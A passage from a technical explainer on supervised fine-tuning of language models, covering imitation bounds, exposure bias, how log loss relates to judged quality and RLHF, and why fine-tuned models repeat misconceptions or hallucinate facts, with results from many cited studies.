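The language experiment was less favourable. The task was to complete a string of three kinds of brackets by closing them in the right order. For each length, Foster and colleagues trained a small transformer as the expert, then trained a randomly initialised copy of its architecture on the expert's strings. Valid strings earned a reward of 1 and all others 0. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the shortfall rose with length. They explain that longer strings require a more complex expert and therefore a larger class, and they found that a measure based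 on the sizes of the expert's weights also rose with length. This explanation is plausible, but the measure is only a rough proxy for complexity, and the shortfall would also have risen if errors had compounded in the classical way. The networks were also not pretrained, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuned language models in either direction.

### Matching a distribution matches every reward

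The distance between two distributions also limits how much their average scores can differ. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_y|P(y)-Q(y)|$$

Let $r$ be any reward between 0 and 1 for a prompt and response. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state an identity for the model's largest possible shortfall:

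$$\max_{0\le r\le1}\Big\{\mathbb E_{p_D}[r]-\mathbb E_{\hat p}[r]\Big\}=D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_D,\hat p)$$

The shortfall is largest when the reward is 1 for responses the demonstrator writes more often than the model does, and 0 for all others. Total variation never exceeds the Hellinger distance, so if the squared Hellinger distance is 0.0037, the shortfall is at most 0.061 for any reward between 0 and 1.

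A model that matches the demonstrator's distribution therefore matches its expected score for usefulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and any other property with a bounded score. Nobody has to define these properties or measure them during training. In this sense SFT targets every good property at once, but only by imitating the demonstrator and only up to the demonstrator's level. It targets bad properties in the same way, since the score could also be a count of false statements.

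A small distance from the demonstrators limits how much better the model can be, as well as how much worse. If 70% of the demonstrators' answers are true and the model's total variation distance from them is 0.05, then between 65% and 75% of the model's sampled answers are true. A model that gives true answers 99% of the time must be at a distance of at least 0.29, so it cannot be a close imitation. Greedy decoding can still give true answers more often than the demonstrators do, because it changes the distribution the answers come from.

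A distance of 0.05 is a weak guarantee against rare harms. If the demonstrators never write dangerous instructions, the model could still write them in 5% of its responses. The distance is also an average over prompts from the training source, so the model could fail on every response to one prompt in twenty and never on the others.

One can also start from the loss. Subtracting the demonstrator's entropy from it gives the KL divergence for the whole response. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half this divergence. The table gives the resulting limit on the shortfall for any reward between 0 and 1.

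| Excess loss per token (nats) | 10 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

A low loss per token therefore guarantees less as responses get longer. To keep the same guarantee, the excess loss per token has to fall in inverse proportion to the response's length. Under the conditions of Foster and colleagues' theorem, training on the same number of longer demonstrations has a similar effect, because the bound for the whole response stays the same.

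*The Coverage Principle* (2025) reports that divergence generally grows with length in practice, even when the token-level loss is modest. But a large divergence does not mean that the model has failed. In one of the paper's experiments, a trained model with a large divergence still gave good responses enough probability that choosing the best of several samples worked. A small distance from the demonstrator guarantees a score near the demonstrator's, but a model that is farther away can also reach or exceed that score.

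### When no model in the class matches the demonstrator

The horizon-independent bound assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly. Without this assumption, minimising the log loss can select a model that gets worse as the text it generates gets longer, even though the model class contains a good model.

For example, suppose that 999 in 1,000 demonstrations are ordinary answers and one is corrupted text, all of the same length, and that the model class contains only two models, A and B. Model A reproduces the ordinary answers perfectly, but its loss on the corrupted text is 5 nats per token higher than B's. Model B is slightly wrong everywhere, with an excess loss of 0.002 nats per token on the ordinary answers. Averaged over the data, the corrupted text adds 0.005 nats per token to A's loss relative to B's, so B has the lower log loss. Yet whatever the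 response length, A differs from the demonstrator only in the one response in a thousand that it fails to reproduce. If B's small errors are independent, its total variation distance from the demonstrator on the ordinary answers is roughly 0.08 at 10 tokens and 0.68 at 1,000.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure this effect by dividing the squared Hellinger distance of the model an algorithm finds by that of the best model in the class. For the log loss, the ratio can grow in proportion to the response length $H$, even with unlimited data. It can be unbounded if some model in the class gives almost no probability to text the demonstrator writes.

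Changing the loss on each token does not remove this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for some classes, any method that fits the next-token distributions one position at a time has a ratio of at least order $H$. They call this the next-token prediction barrier. Their proof uses models that, unlike transformers, have separate parameters for every position. The best of these models has a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$, which is less than $10^{-60}$ at 200 tokens, so even 200 times as much would be harmless in practice. The theorem therefore rules out a guaranteed constant ratio for such methods, but leaves open whether the growth must cause noticeable damage.

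The demonstrations contain enough information to do better. The $\rho$-estimator, a statistical method, compares each candidate model with every other on whole responses, using a bounded function instead of the logarithm so that no single response can dominate. It achieves a constant ratio at any response length, but it requires solving a minimisation with a maximisation inside it, which is impractical for large models.

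Rohatgi and colleagues then asked whether any efficient algorithm could do as well. They studied a simple class in which the logits are linear combinations of fixed features, and assumed that no efficient algorithm can learn certain hidden parity rules from noisy examples, a standard kind of cryptographic assumption. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant ratio in the worst case, or even one that grows as slowly as $e^{(\log H)^{1-c}}$ for some fixed $c>0$ when there are at least as many features as tokens. This function grows more slowly than any power of $H$, so the result does not rule out a ratio of $\sqrt H$. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they found an efficient algorithm that learns blocks of $K$ tokens together and reduces the ratio from order $H$ to order $H/K$, for any constant $K$.

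These are worst-case results, and real demonstrations may be much easier to learn from. The hardness result also does not apply when the learner has access to the demonstrator's probabilities, for example when the demonstrator is another language model whose weights are available.

### Error accumulation in long generations

Accuracy often falls as outputs get longer, but that alone is not evidence of exposure bias, because longer tasks can be harder for other reasons. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a measure by Arora and colleagues that separates exposure bias from task difficulty when the demonstrator is a model. The measure compares the student's divergence from the teacher on prefixes the student wrote with a baseline, the divergence expected without exposure bias. If the student diverges by 0.03 nats per token on its own text and the baseline is 0.02, the excess is 50%.

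*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) looked for exposure bias in four-billion-parameter models that had first trained on text written by larger teacher models. It compared a student's next-token predictions after its own prefixes with its predictions after the teacher's prefixes, and concluded that errors accumulate rapidly once the student generates its own context. However, some of the divergence between these predictions may reflect changes of style that leave the answer correct, so it does not measure how many mistakes the student makes.

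In another experiment, *Through the Valley* (2025) fine-tuned small models on long worked solutions and tested them on 400 arithmetic problems. After 8,000 demonstrations, most models wrote much longer answers and made more arithmetic errors. Accuracy gradually recovered with more demonstrations. This recovery would be expected if more data brings the model's distribution closer to the demonstrator's, but the study did not measure that distance.

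Measurements on 2025 assistants contradict the assumption of a constant error rate. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet without tools on repetitive tasks, such as shifting every letter in a string by one place or adding long numbers. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the chance of a perfect answer would fall exponentially with length. It fell faster than that on all 19 combinations of model and task, with a sharp drop at lengths between 7 and 344. *LongProc* (2025) found a similar pattern in most of its long procedural tasks. Hou and colleagues do not determine the mechanism, and neither result establishes that early errors cause later ones, since a longer problem may also make each step harder from the start.

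In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested the causal claim directly on factual writing. GPT-4o wrote biographies of different lengths, and the share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. The researchers then put a factual error into the opening sentence and let the model continue. The share of supported facts in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the share over everything after the opening was slightly higher with the error (91.2%) than without it (90.8%). They concluded that factuality declines with length mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows reliably. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) had also found that language models could recover from bad prefixes and that the damage did not grow with prefix length.

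Errors did cause further errors in a task that resembles bookkeeping. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers, and asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run. To find the cause, they replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. They scored each turn by whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect after a correct history but still became less accurate after one with errors.

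Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to predict likely continuations. A record full of wrong totals probably has a careless author, so a model that imitates well would continue it with more wrong totals. The loss does not separately reward recovering from mistakes, and a model can learn to recover only if the demonstrations include mistakes followed by corrections or if it generalises from other text.

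The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier total was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of continuing the pattern. But their context also left out the reasoning from earlier turns, and they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing earlier turns also reduced the effect in ordinary models, so the training method, the context or both could explain the result.

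## Usefulness: differences between answers that the loss does not register

The SFT loss on a demonstration depends only on the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated text. It therefore cannot reflect that an answer differing from the demonstration in every word can be just as useful, or that one differing in a single digit can be dangerous.

Suppose someone asks how many milligrams of ibuprofen an adult can take at once, and the demonstrator's next token is "400". Two models each give this token a probability of 0.6. Model A puts the remaining 0.4 on "four", the start of "four hundred", and model B puts it on "4000".

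| Next token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "400" (observed) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "four" | 0.4 | almost 0 |
| "4000" | almost 0 | 0.4 |
| Loss (nats) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

With sampling, model B gives ten times the right dose 40% of the time, while model A is almost always right. With greedy decoding, both models would answer "400", so the difference would not show.

The update also treats the two alternatives alike, lowering the logit of "four" in model A exactly as much as that of "4000" in model B. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by rewriting cross-entropy as a reward for single tokens, much as Wu and colleagues did for whole responses. Every token other than the observed one receives a reward of 0.

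Moving probability among whole responses that the demonstrator did not write also leaves the loss on the demonstration unchanged. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property local. Locality makes log loss practical for text, but it means that the quality of the other responses cannot affect the loss.

### When more demonstrations separate the two models

The example concerns a single demonstration. If 60% of demonstrators write "400" and 40% write "four hundred", model A matches these proportions and has an expected loss of 0.67 nats. Model B, if it gives "four" a probability of 0.001, has an expected loss of 3.07 nats. With five demonstrations of this prompt, there is only an 8% chance that all of them use "400" and so fail to separate the models.

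If every demonstrator writes "400", the models stay tied on this prompt however many demonstrations there are. Ideal training would make the tie harmless by raising the probability of "400" to 1, leaving nothing for the overdose. But most prompts in a real dataset occur once, and a network with limited capacity may never get beyond 0.6, in which case the loss on this prompt is the same wherever the other 0.4 goes. For a prompt unlike any in the dataset, the model's probabilities depend on how it generalises. It may learn from thousands of other answers that people vary their wording but rarely multiply a dose by ten. Pretraining probably makes this easier, which would explain why real models make fewer such errors than the formula alone would allow.

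### Adding the size of an error

For numbers, researchers have added some of the missing information to the loss. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2025), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, point out that cross-entropy treats number tokens as unordered categories, so it cannot reflect how close two numbers are. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism.

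As a remedy, Zausinger and colleagues propose the number token loss, an extra term that applies only where the observed token is a number. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes two versions. One takes the average of the number tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, and squares its distance from the correct number. Suppose the correct number is 400. If a model gives "400" a probability of 0.6 and "450" a probability of 0.4, the average is 420 and the penalty is 400. With "4000" in place of "450", the average is 1,840 and the penalty is about two million. This version can miss errors that cancel out, since a model split evenly between 300 and 500 has an average of 400 and no penalty. The other version uses the Wasserstein distance, which for a single correct number is the probability-weighted average distance from it, so the same even split gets a penalty of 100.

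Numerical distance is only sometimes a good measure of harm. A telephone number off by one is as useless as one off by a million. The term also does not apply to "four hundred", whose tokens are words, so it penalises model B's overdose but does not count model A's alternative as correct.

### Information that a demonstration cannot carry

Each record in an SFT dataset consists of a prompt, a response and a mask. It has no field for the size of an error or for at least three other things that people know about answers.

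- A ranking of two answers. If both answers are in the dataset, training makes both more probable. If a developer removes the worse one, training no longer uses the comparison.
- A bad answer marked as bad. Reversing the sign of the loss would make the answer less probable, but $\log p$ falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The reversed loss therefore has no minimum, and a few bad answers could dominate training.
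- The effect on the reader. Whether someone took the right dose becomes known only after the answer, and the formula has no variable for it.

Other losses do have a place for some of this. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on pairs of summaries in which a person had preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$:

$$\ell(x,y_w,y_l)=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

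The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred summary 2 points higher than the other summary, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. The loss therefore depends directly on which summary is preferred.

### Likelihood and quality in summarisation

Stiennon and colleagues gave three reasons why maximising the likelihood of human text can fail to produce good text. The objective does not distinguish important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It rewards models for putting probability on every human demonstration, including poor ones. Exposure bias can also make the generated text worse. The ibuprofen example illustrates the first problem, and the 70/30 split between true and false answers illustrates the second.

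To test an alternative, they used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its author. They kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the influence of length. They fine-tuned models on these summaries and then applied RLHF, using human comparisons between pairs of summaries. The main measure was how often people preferred a model's summary to the original poster's.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback won 61% of these comparisons, while a supervised model ten times as large won 43%. SFT trains a model to imitate the demonstrator, and a perfect imitator would be expected to win about half the time, so the supervised model was not far from its target. That target was modest, since labelers gave the top score on a seven-point scale to only 23% of the posters' summaries. They gave it to 20% of the summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and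 45% of those by the human-feedback model of the same size.

Part of the advantage comes from length, because models trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries, which can include more of the post. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. After adjusting for length, people still preferred the human-feedback model's summary to the poster's about 65% of the time, roughly five percentage points less than without the adjustment.

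The labelers who judged the summaries had also supplied preferences for training, so the reward model may have learned their particular tastes. Those tastes were probably not highly idiosyncratic, since the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Ouyang and colleagues later tested this possibility for InstructGPT with labelers who had produced none of the training data, and they ranked the models similarly to the labelers who had.

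Stiennon and colleagues also tested the loss more directly, by measuring how well a summary's log-probability under the supervised model predicts which of two summaries people prefer. For pairs written by the human-feedback models, log-probability matched people's preferences at most 50% of the time, no better than chance, and larger supervised models were not reliably better. The reward models matched them 62% of the time. These pairs are hard to rank because both summaries come from a model that has already improved a great deal, but a developer who wants to improve a good model further has to make such comparisons.

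The reward model also detected small changes that reversed a summary's meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But the reward model sometimes misjudged quality. When a human editor improved a summary and made it shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time. When the researchers optimised summaries too strongly against an earlier version of the reward model, the summaries became worse, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

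### How ratings can improve while the loss gets worse

In the InstructGPT work, validation loss worsened after the first pass through the demonstrations, while human ratings kept improving with further training. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain why, but a possible explanation is the way the loss averages over tokens.

Suppose half of the held-out tokens are facts with one correct answer, and the other half are choices between two phrasings that demonstrators use equally often. Further training makes the model more confident about both kinds of token.

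| Held-out tokens | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts: probability of the correct token | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Facts: loss | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Wording: probabilities of the two phrasings | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Wording: expected loss | 0.69 | 1.52 |
| Average loss | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The loss rises by about a third, although the later model is right far more often and its most probable phrasing is as good as the other one. A human rater who reads one answer cannot tell that the model now assigns too much probability to its wording.

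*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports similar evidence from pretraining, where ordinary autoregressive models kept improving on multiple-choice tests after their validation loss had started to rise. The loss depends on the absolute probability of the correct text, whereas a multiple-choice score depends on whether the correct option is more probable than the others. The gap between the correct option and the others kept widening. If the NLL of the correct option rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while that of a wrong option rises from 2.2 to 4.0, the loss is worse, but the correct option has become more probable relative to the wrong one.

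Overconfidence may not fully explain the rise in InstructGPT's loss. Dividing the logits by a constant fitted on held-out data, then recomputing the loss, would show how much of the rise overconfidence accounts for.

### Loss and judged quality in recent models

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports a much larger test, run at the company Baseten. The researchers used four customers' tasks, on security, property leasing, customer support and document writing, each with its own measure of quality. They kept the model, dataset and fine-tuning method fixed, varied the learning rate and batch size, and compared the loss with the scores GPT-5.5 gave the answers.

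Lower loss went with better answers. The rank correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.38 to −0.88 across two models and two fine-tuning methods, where −1 would mean that one order was exactly the reverse of the other. One would expect this when the demonstrations are good. O'Neill and colleagues had generated them by revising model outputs until they passed the task's evaluation, so imitating them more closely should raise the score. They acknowledge that the judge is therefore not independent of the training data. The correlation could be much weaker with demonstrations of mixed quality.

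The relationship did not hold between model families. On some of the tasks, Llama models had a lower loss before fine-tuning than Qwen models of similar size but received lower scores. Differences between the tokenisers may explain part of this mismatch. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a text, giving each a total loss of 100 nats. If one model's tokeniser splits the text into 200 tokens and the other's splits it into 250, their losses per token are 0.5 and 0.4 nats.

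The link between validation loss and task scores also weakened when training lasted longer. In separate runs of one, two, four and eight passes over 5,000 examples, the loss was lowest at about two passes and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, while the scores stayed level or rose through eight passes. Stopping at the lowest loss would have missed some improvement in the task. It would also have avoided a decline in instruction following, which the task scores do not measure. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions such as length limits, one Qwen3-8B model fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. The untuned model had scored 0.78. The validation set contained only examples of the customer's task, so its loss could not measure this decline, and the fact that it rose over the same period may be a coincidence.

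*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found a larger discrepancy in ALFWorld, a simulation in which an agent carries out household tasks through text commands. Llama-3.1-8B reached its lowest validation loss within the first few of 50 passes of fine-tuning. Its success rate often kept rising long afterwards, even on harder tasks than those in training, although some late checkpoints suddenly got worse. An agent's success depends on a few decisions per task, so the average loss over all the tokens it writes may be a particularly poor guide to whether it succeeds.

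*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) found the opposite in an experiment with code. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was also among the best by pass@100, the share of problems for which at least one of 100 sampled programs is correct. On the programming benchmark MBPP+, this share was 88.4% after both one and two training passes and 87.2% after three. The differences are small, but the choice of measure may explain why validation loss was a better guide to performance here. With 100 attempts, a model benefits from keeping several approaches probable. Log loss penalises a model for abandoning approaches that the demonstrators use, whereas a judge who reads only one answer does not.

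### Predicting results after reinforcement learning

That kind of breadth matters when reinforcement learning follows SFT. If a model samples eight answers to a problem and none is correct, a reward for correctness doesn't favour any of them. With a 5% chance of success per answer, at least one of the eight is correct 34% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, this falls to 0.8%. A model that has become very good at one approach may be more accurate after SFT but gain less from reinforcement learning.

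Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this on mathematics, using more than a million hours of processor time. They fine-tuned models with different numbers of examples and passes through the data, applied the same reinforcement learning to each, and examined which measurement taken after SFT best predicted how the models ranked after reinforcement learning. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

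| Measurement after SFT | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one answer | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Prediction from held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Training for eight passes gave higher accuracy after SFT than training for two, but a visibly worse result after reinforcement learning. In this case, the rising held-out loss was a better guide to the later result than accuracy was.

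Dataset size may account for some of the correlation, because runs with more distinct examples would tend to have both a lower loss and better results. Kang and colleagues excluded Qwen3-4B from the correlations because its results after reinforcement learning were much the same whatever SFT it had received. They also could not use the loss to choose between different sets of demonstrations, the decision for which a measure of quality is most needed, because each set had its own validation data. For that comparison, pass@64 reached correlations of 0.94 and 0.98, and accuracy reached about 0.7.

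Two other experiments fit this account. *PriFT* (2026) compared ordinary SFT with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Dynamic Fine-Tuning produced the stronger model at first, but that model gained less from reinforcement learning, especially when it had 16 attempts at the test. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on a general instruction dataset and then trained it by reinforcement learning. The final result was worse the more SFT steps the model had taken, and the best result came without SFT. Even 10 steps, out of nearly 800 in one pass through the data, had some negative effects. Overfitting through repetition can hardly explain damage that early, so a mismatch between the general demonstrations and the later task is more likely.

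### Would better demonstrations be enough?

The summarisation experiment compared training on human preferences with SFT on summaries written by Reddit posters. SFT on careful demonstrations might have done as well. Stiennon and colleagues concede that they did not test this, because collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time and they could not also collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations.

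InstructGPT provides a partial test, because its demonstrations came from contractors who had been selected and instructed. People still preferred InstructGPT's answers to the SFT model's 73.4% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. But InstructGPT also used rankings for 33,000 prompts, so the extra human work could explain part of its advantage.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), by Ren, Wang and colleagues, shows how much a model can gain from better demonstrations. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on different sets of solutions to about 20,000 mathematics problems, using the same loss each time. One set had human solutions of mixed quality, some with missing steps. Another had solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B whose final answers had passed an automatic check. A third added that model's long reasoning before each solution.

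| Solutions used in training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Instructions (IFEval) | Open-ended answers (AlpacaEval, reward score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 0.53 |
| Human, mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 52.8% | −0.45 |
| Checked, without reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 71.7% | 2.11 |
| Checked, with reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 68.9% | 1.42 |

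The choice of solutions determined whether SFT improved or damaged the model. The effect extended to programming and general instructions, although all the problems were mathematical. The human and checked solutions differ in more than correctness. Qwen3-32B is already a trained assistant, and the improvement on open-ended answers suggests that the base model learned Qwen3-32B's manner of answering as well as its mathematics.

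Ren and colleagues also trained the same base model on the same problems with reinforcement learning, using the same number of updates. SFT on the checked solutions did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and the results on general abilities were mixed. The two methods used different amounts of total computation, and SFT had the benefit of a larger model's solutions. Even so, the comparison clearly shows that a loss without a measure of quality need not produce a worse model.

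The reply is right about what SFT can achieve, but the loss still does not distinguish good solutions from bad ones. In this experiment, the automatic check did that before training began. SFT also needs good demonstrations, and Stiennon and colleagues expect comparisons to be more practical than demonstrations where writing a good answer takes great skill or time, because a person may recognise a better answer without being able to write one.

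### Would labels on individual tokens be enough?

Labelers could also mark the tokens that are wrong. A suitable loss for a marked token is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. Unlike the reversed SFT loss, it has a minimum, which is zero at $p = 0$. If a labeler marks "4000" as bad, this adds 0.51 nats to model B's loss and almost nothing to model A's, so a single labeled example is enough to distinguish the two models.

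The earlier experiment suggests that such labels can work, but the researchers had planted the wrong answers they masked, so they knew where the errors were. A labeler would have to find the errors, usually in text the model wrote, because a competent demonstrator would not have written "4000".

Many faults also have no specific location in the text. In the summarisation study, human feedback most improved coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary includes. A summary that omits the main point may contain no wrong words, and the only token a labeler could fairly mark might be the one that ends it too soon.

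## Truthfulness: copied falsehoods and facts the model does not know

SFT can lead a model to make false statements in two ways. When the demonstrations are false, a model that minimises the loss reproduces them, as in the example where 30% of demonstrators gave a false answer. When the demonstrations are true but state facts the model never learned, it can learn how demonstrators state them without learning the facts themselves. A developer can prevent copying by removing false demonstrations, but this doesn't fix missing knowledge, because the demonstrations in that case are already true.

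### Falsehoods copied from the data

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. They contrast this with errors a model makes because it has learned poorly, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). A model that fits its training text better should make fewer multiplication errors but repeat popular misconceptions more faithfully.

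The TruthfulQA benchmark has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. GPT-3, for example, answered that you may develop arthritis if you crack your knuckles a lot. The most truthful model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but uninformative answer about glass and light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

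The 58% is not an estimate of GPT-3's accuracy on ordinary questions, because Lin and colleagues tried many of their draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. This selection could also have favoured questions that were hard because of their wording. As a check, they asked questions with the same syntax that did not involve misconceptions. The larger models did better on these, which supports the view that the models' false answers were imitated. "No comment" counted as truthful, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by never answering. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative.

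Most of these models had no fine-tuning, so they imitated web text. In SFT, careful demonstrations can replace a common misconception with the correct answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training after pretraining does reduce misconceptions and conspiracy theories. According to *DISCO* (2025), the benchmark's creators have since removed outdated questions and now recommend a version in which the model chooses between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) deals with another problem, surface features of the answer options that give away which one is true. Developers still report scores on the older multiple-choice version. In *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 58.2% on that version, which is not comparable with GPT-3's 58%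 for written answers.

### Guessing a fact and stating it as known

Suppose the training set contains many questions about birthdays. Every response gives the correct date in the form "She was born on 14 March", and none is "I don't know". Someone then asks the fine-tuned model for a birthday it never learned. The model has learned from the demonstrations to answer such a question with a date, but not which date to give.

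Let $h$ be a fact that the demonstrator knows and that neither the prompt nor the model's parameters contain. The demonstrator writes from a distribution $p_D(y\mid x,h)$. A model without $h$ minimises its expected loss by averaging over the possible values:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,p_D(y\mid x,h)$$

Here $P(h\mid x)$ is the probability of each value given only the information the model has. Sampling from this average is the same as drawing a value of $h$ from $P(h\mid x)$ and then writing what a demonstrator who had observed it would write. In the birthday example, the model picks one of 365 dates and states it as confidently as the demonstrators stated the dates they knew. This is consistent with the earlier result that ideal training reproduces the demonstrator, because with unlimited data the model would have learned each person's birthday, whereas here it has to answer about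 someone whose birthday it has not learned.

If all dates are equally common, the expected loss on the date is $\ln 365$, or 5.90 nats. If the model instead gave a probability $q$ to "I don't know", which no demonstrator writes, the loss would rise by $-\ln(1-q)$, which is 0.69 nats at $q=0.5$ and 2.30 nats at $q=0.9$. The model with the lowest loss therefore never abstains and is right once in 365 times. Its probabilities reflect its uncertainty because they are spread over the whole year, but a reader sees only one date. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for their first author's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

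Adding some demonstrations of "I don't know" doesn't fully solve the problem if the demonstrators base them on their own knowledge. Suppose the demonstrators know 90% of the birthdays people ask about and the model knows 40%, all of which the demonstrators also know. If the model cannot tell which of the remaining questions the demonstrators could answer, it minimises the loss by saying "I don't know" to 10% of all questions and guessing on 50%. Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrators would learn to say it doesn't know things it does know, which is less dangerous but hides its abilities. The mismatch affects skills too. If the demonstrators use a calculator whenever they would struggle with a sum, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic learns to use it too rarely.

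In principle, the developer could put everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt, but too much of that knowledge is implicit. If something is missing, the developer cannot tell from the model's output.

A 2024 forum post, *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, explains why good demonstrations of uncertainty are hard to write. An annotator who writes an expert's answer needs to find out only what is true, but to write "I don't know" in the right places, they must also find out what the model knows. A correct answer that is a good demonstration for a large model might teach a small one to guess. The post regards this difficulty as practical rather than fundamental, and suggests a second round of training on the model's own answers to encourage caution where they were false or inconsistent.

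The post also argues that guesses lead to further guesses. In training text, an expert's earlier sentences are good evidence about the later ones, so a model learns to rely on them, and it then relies on sentences it has made up too. Zhao and colleagues' experiment gives this little support. They planted an error in the first sentence of a biography, and it hardly affected the accuracy of the rest.

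### What the theorems say about pretraining

Hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, can arise even when all the training text is true. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for a simplified setting without prompts, under the following conditions:

- The training data consists of $n$ independent documents, each with at most one factual claim, and all the claims are true.
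- The facts are arbitrary, such as who ate what for lunch. After training, all claims absent from the data are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.
- False claims far outnumber true ones, with at most $e^{-s}$ true claims for each false one.

Let $\widehat{MF}$ be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the data, divided by $n$. Then for any training algorithm, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

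$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Calibration here applies to whole claims. If a model is calibrated, the claims to which it assigns a given probability appear in real text with that frequency on average.

The proof uses the Good–Turing estimate, which takes the share of documents stating a fact that appears only once in the data as an estimate of how often the next document will state a fact that is not in the data. A calibrated model must assign roughly that much probability to unseen claims. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. For example, take a million documents, one true claim for every million false ones and $\delta=0.01$. If 20% of the documents state a fact that appears only once, a calibrated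 model hallucinates in at least 19.3% of its output.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to prompts and to answers of "I don't know". Each prompt $c$ now has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the other prompts, and a set $E_c$ of false answers. The training data gives either the correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. With probability at least 99%,

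$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\text{miscalibration}$$

For birthdays, which have 364 false answers each, a calibrated model errs at least 18% of the time when there are 100 million examples and the singleton rate is 20%. This bound is nearly the best possible, because some calibrated algorithm has an error rate at most slightly above the singleton rate.

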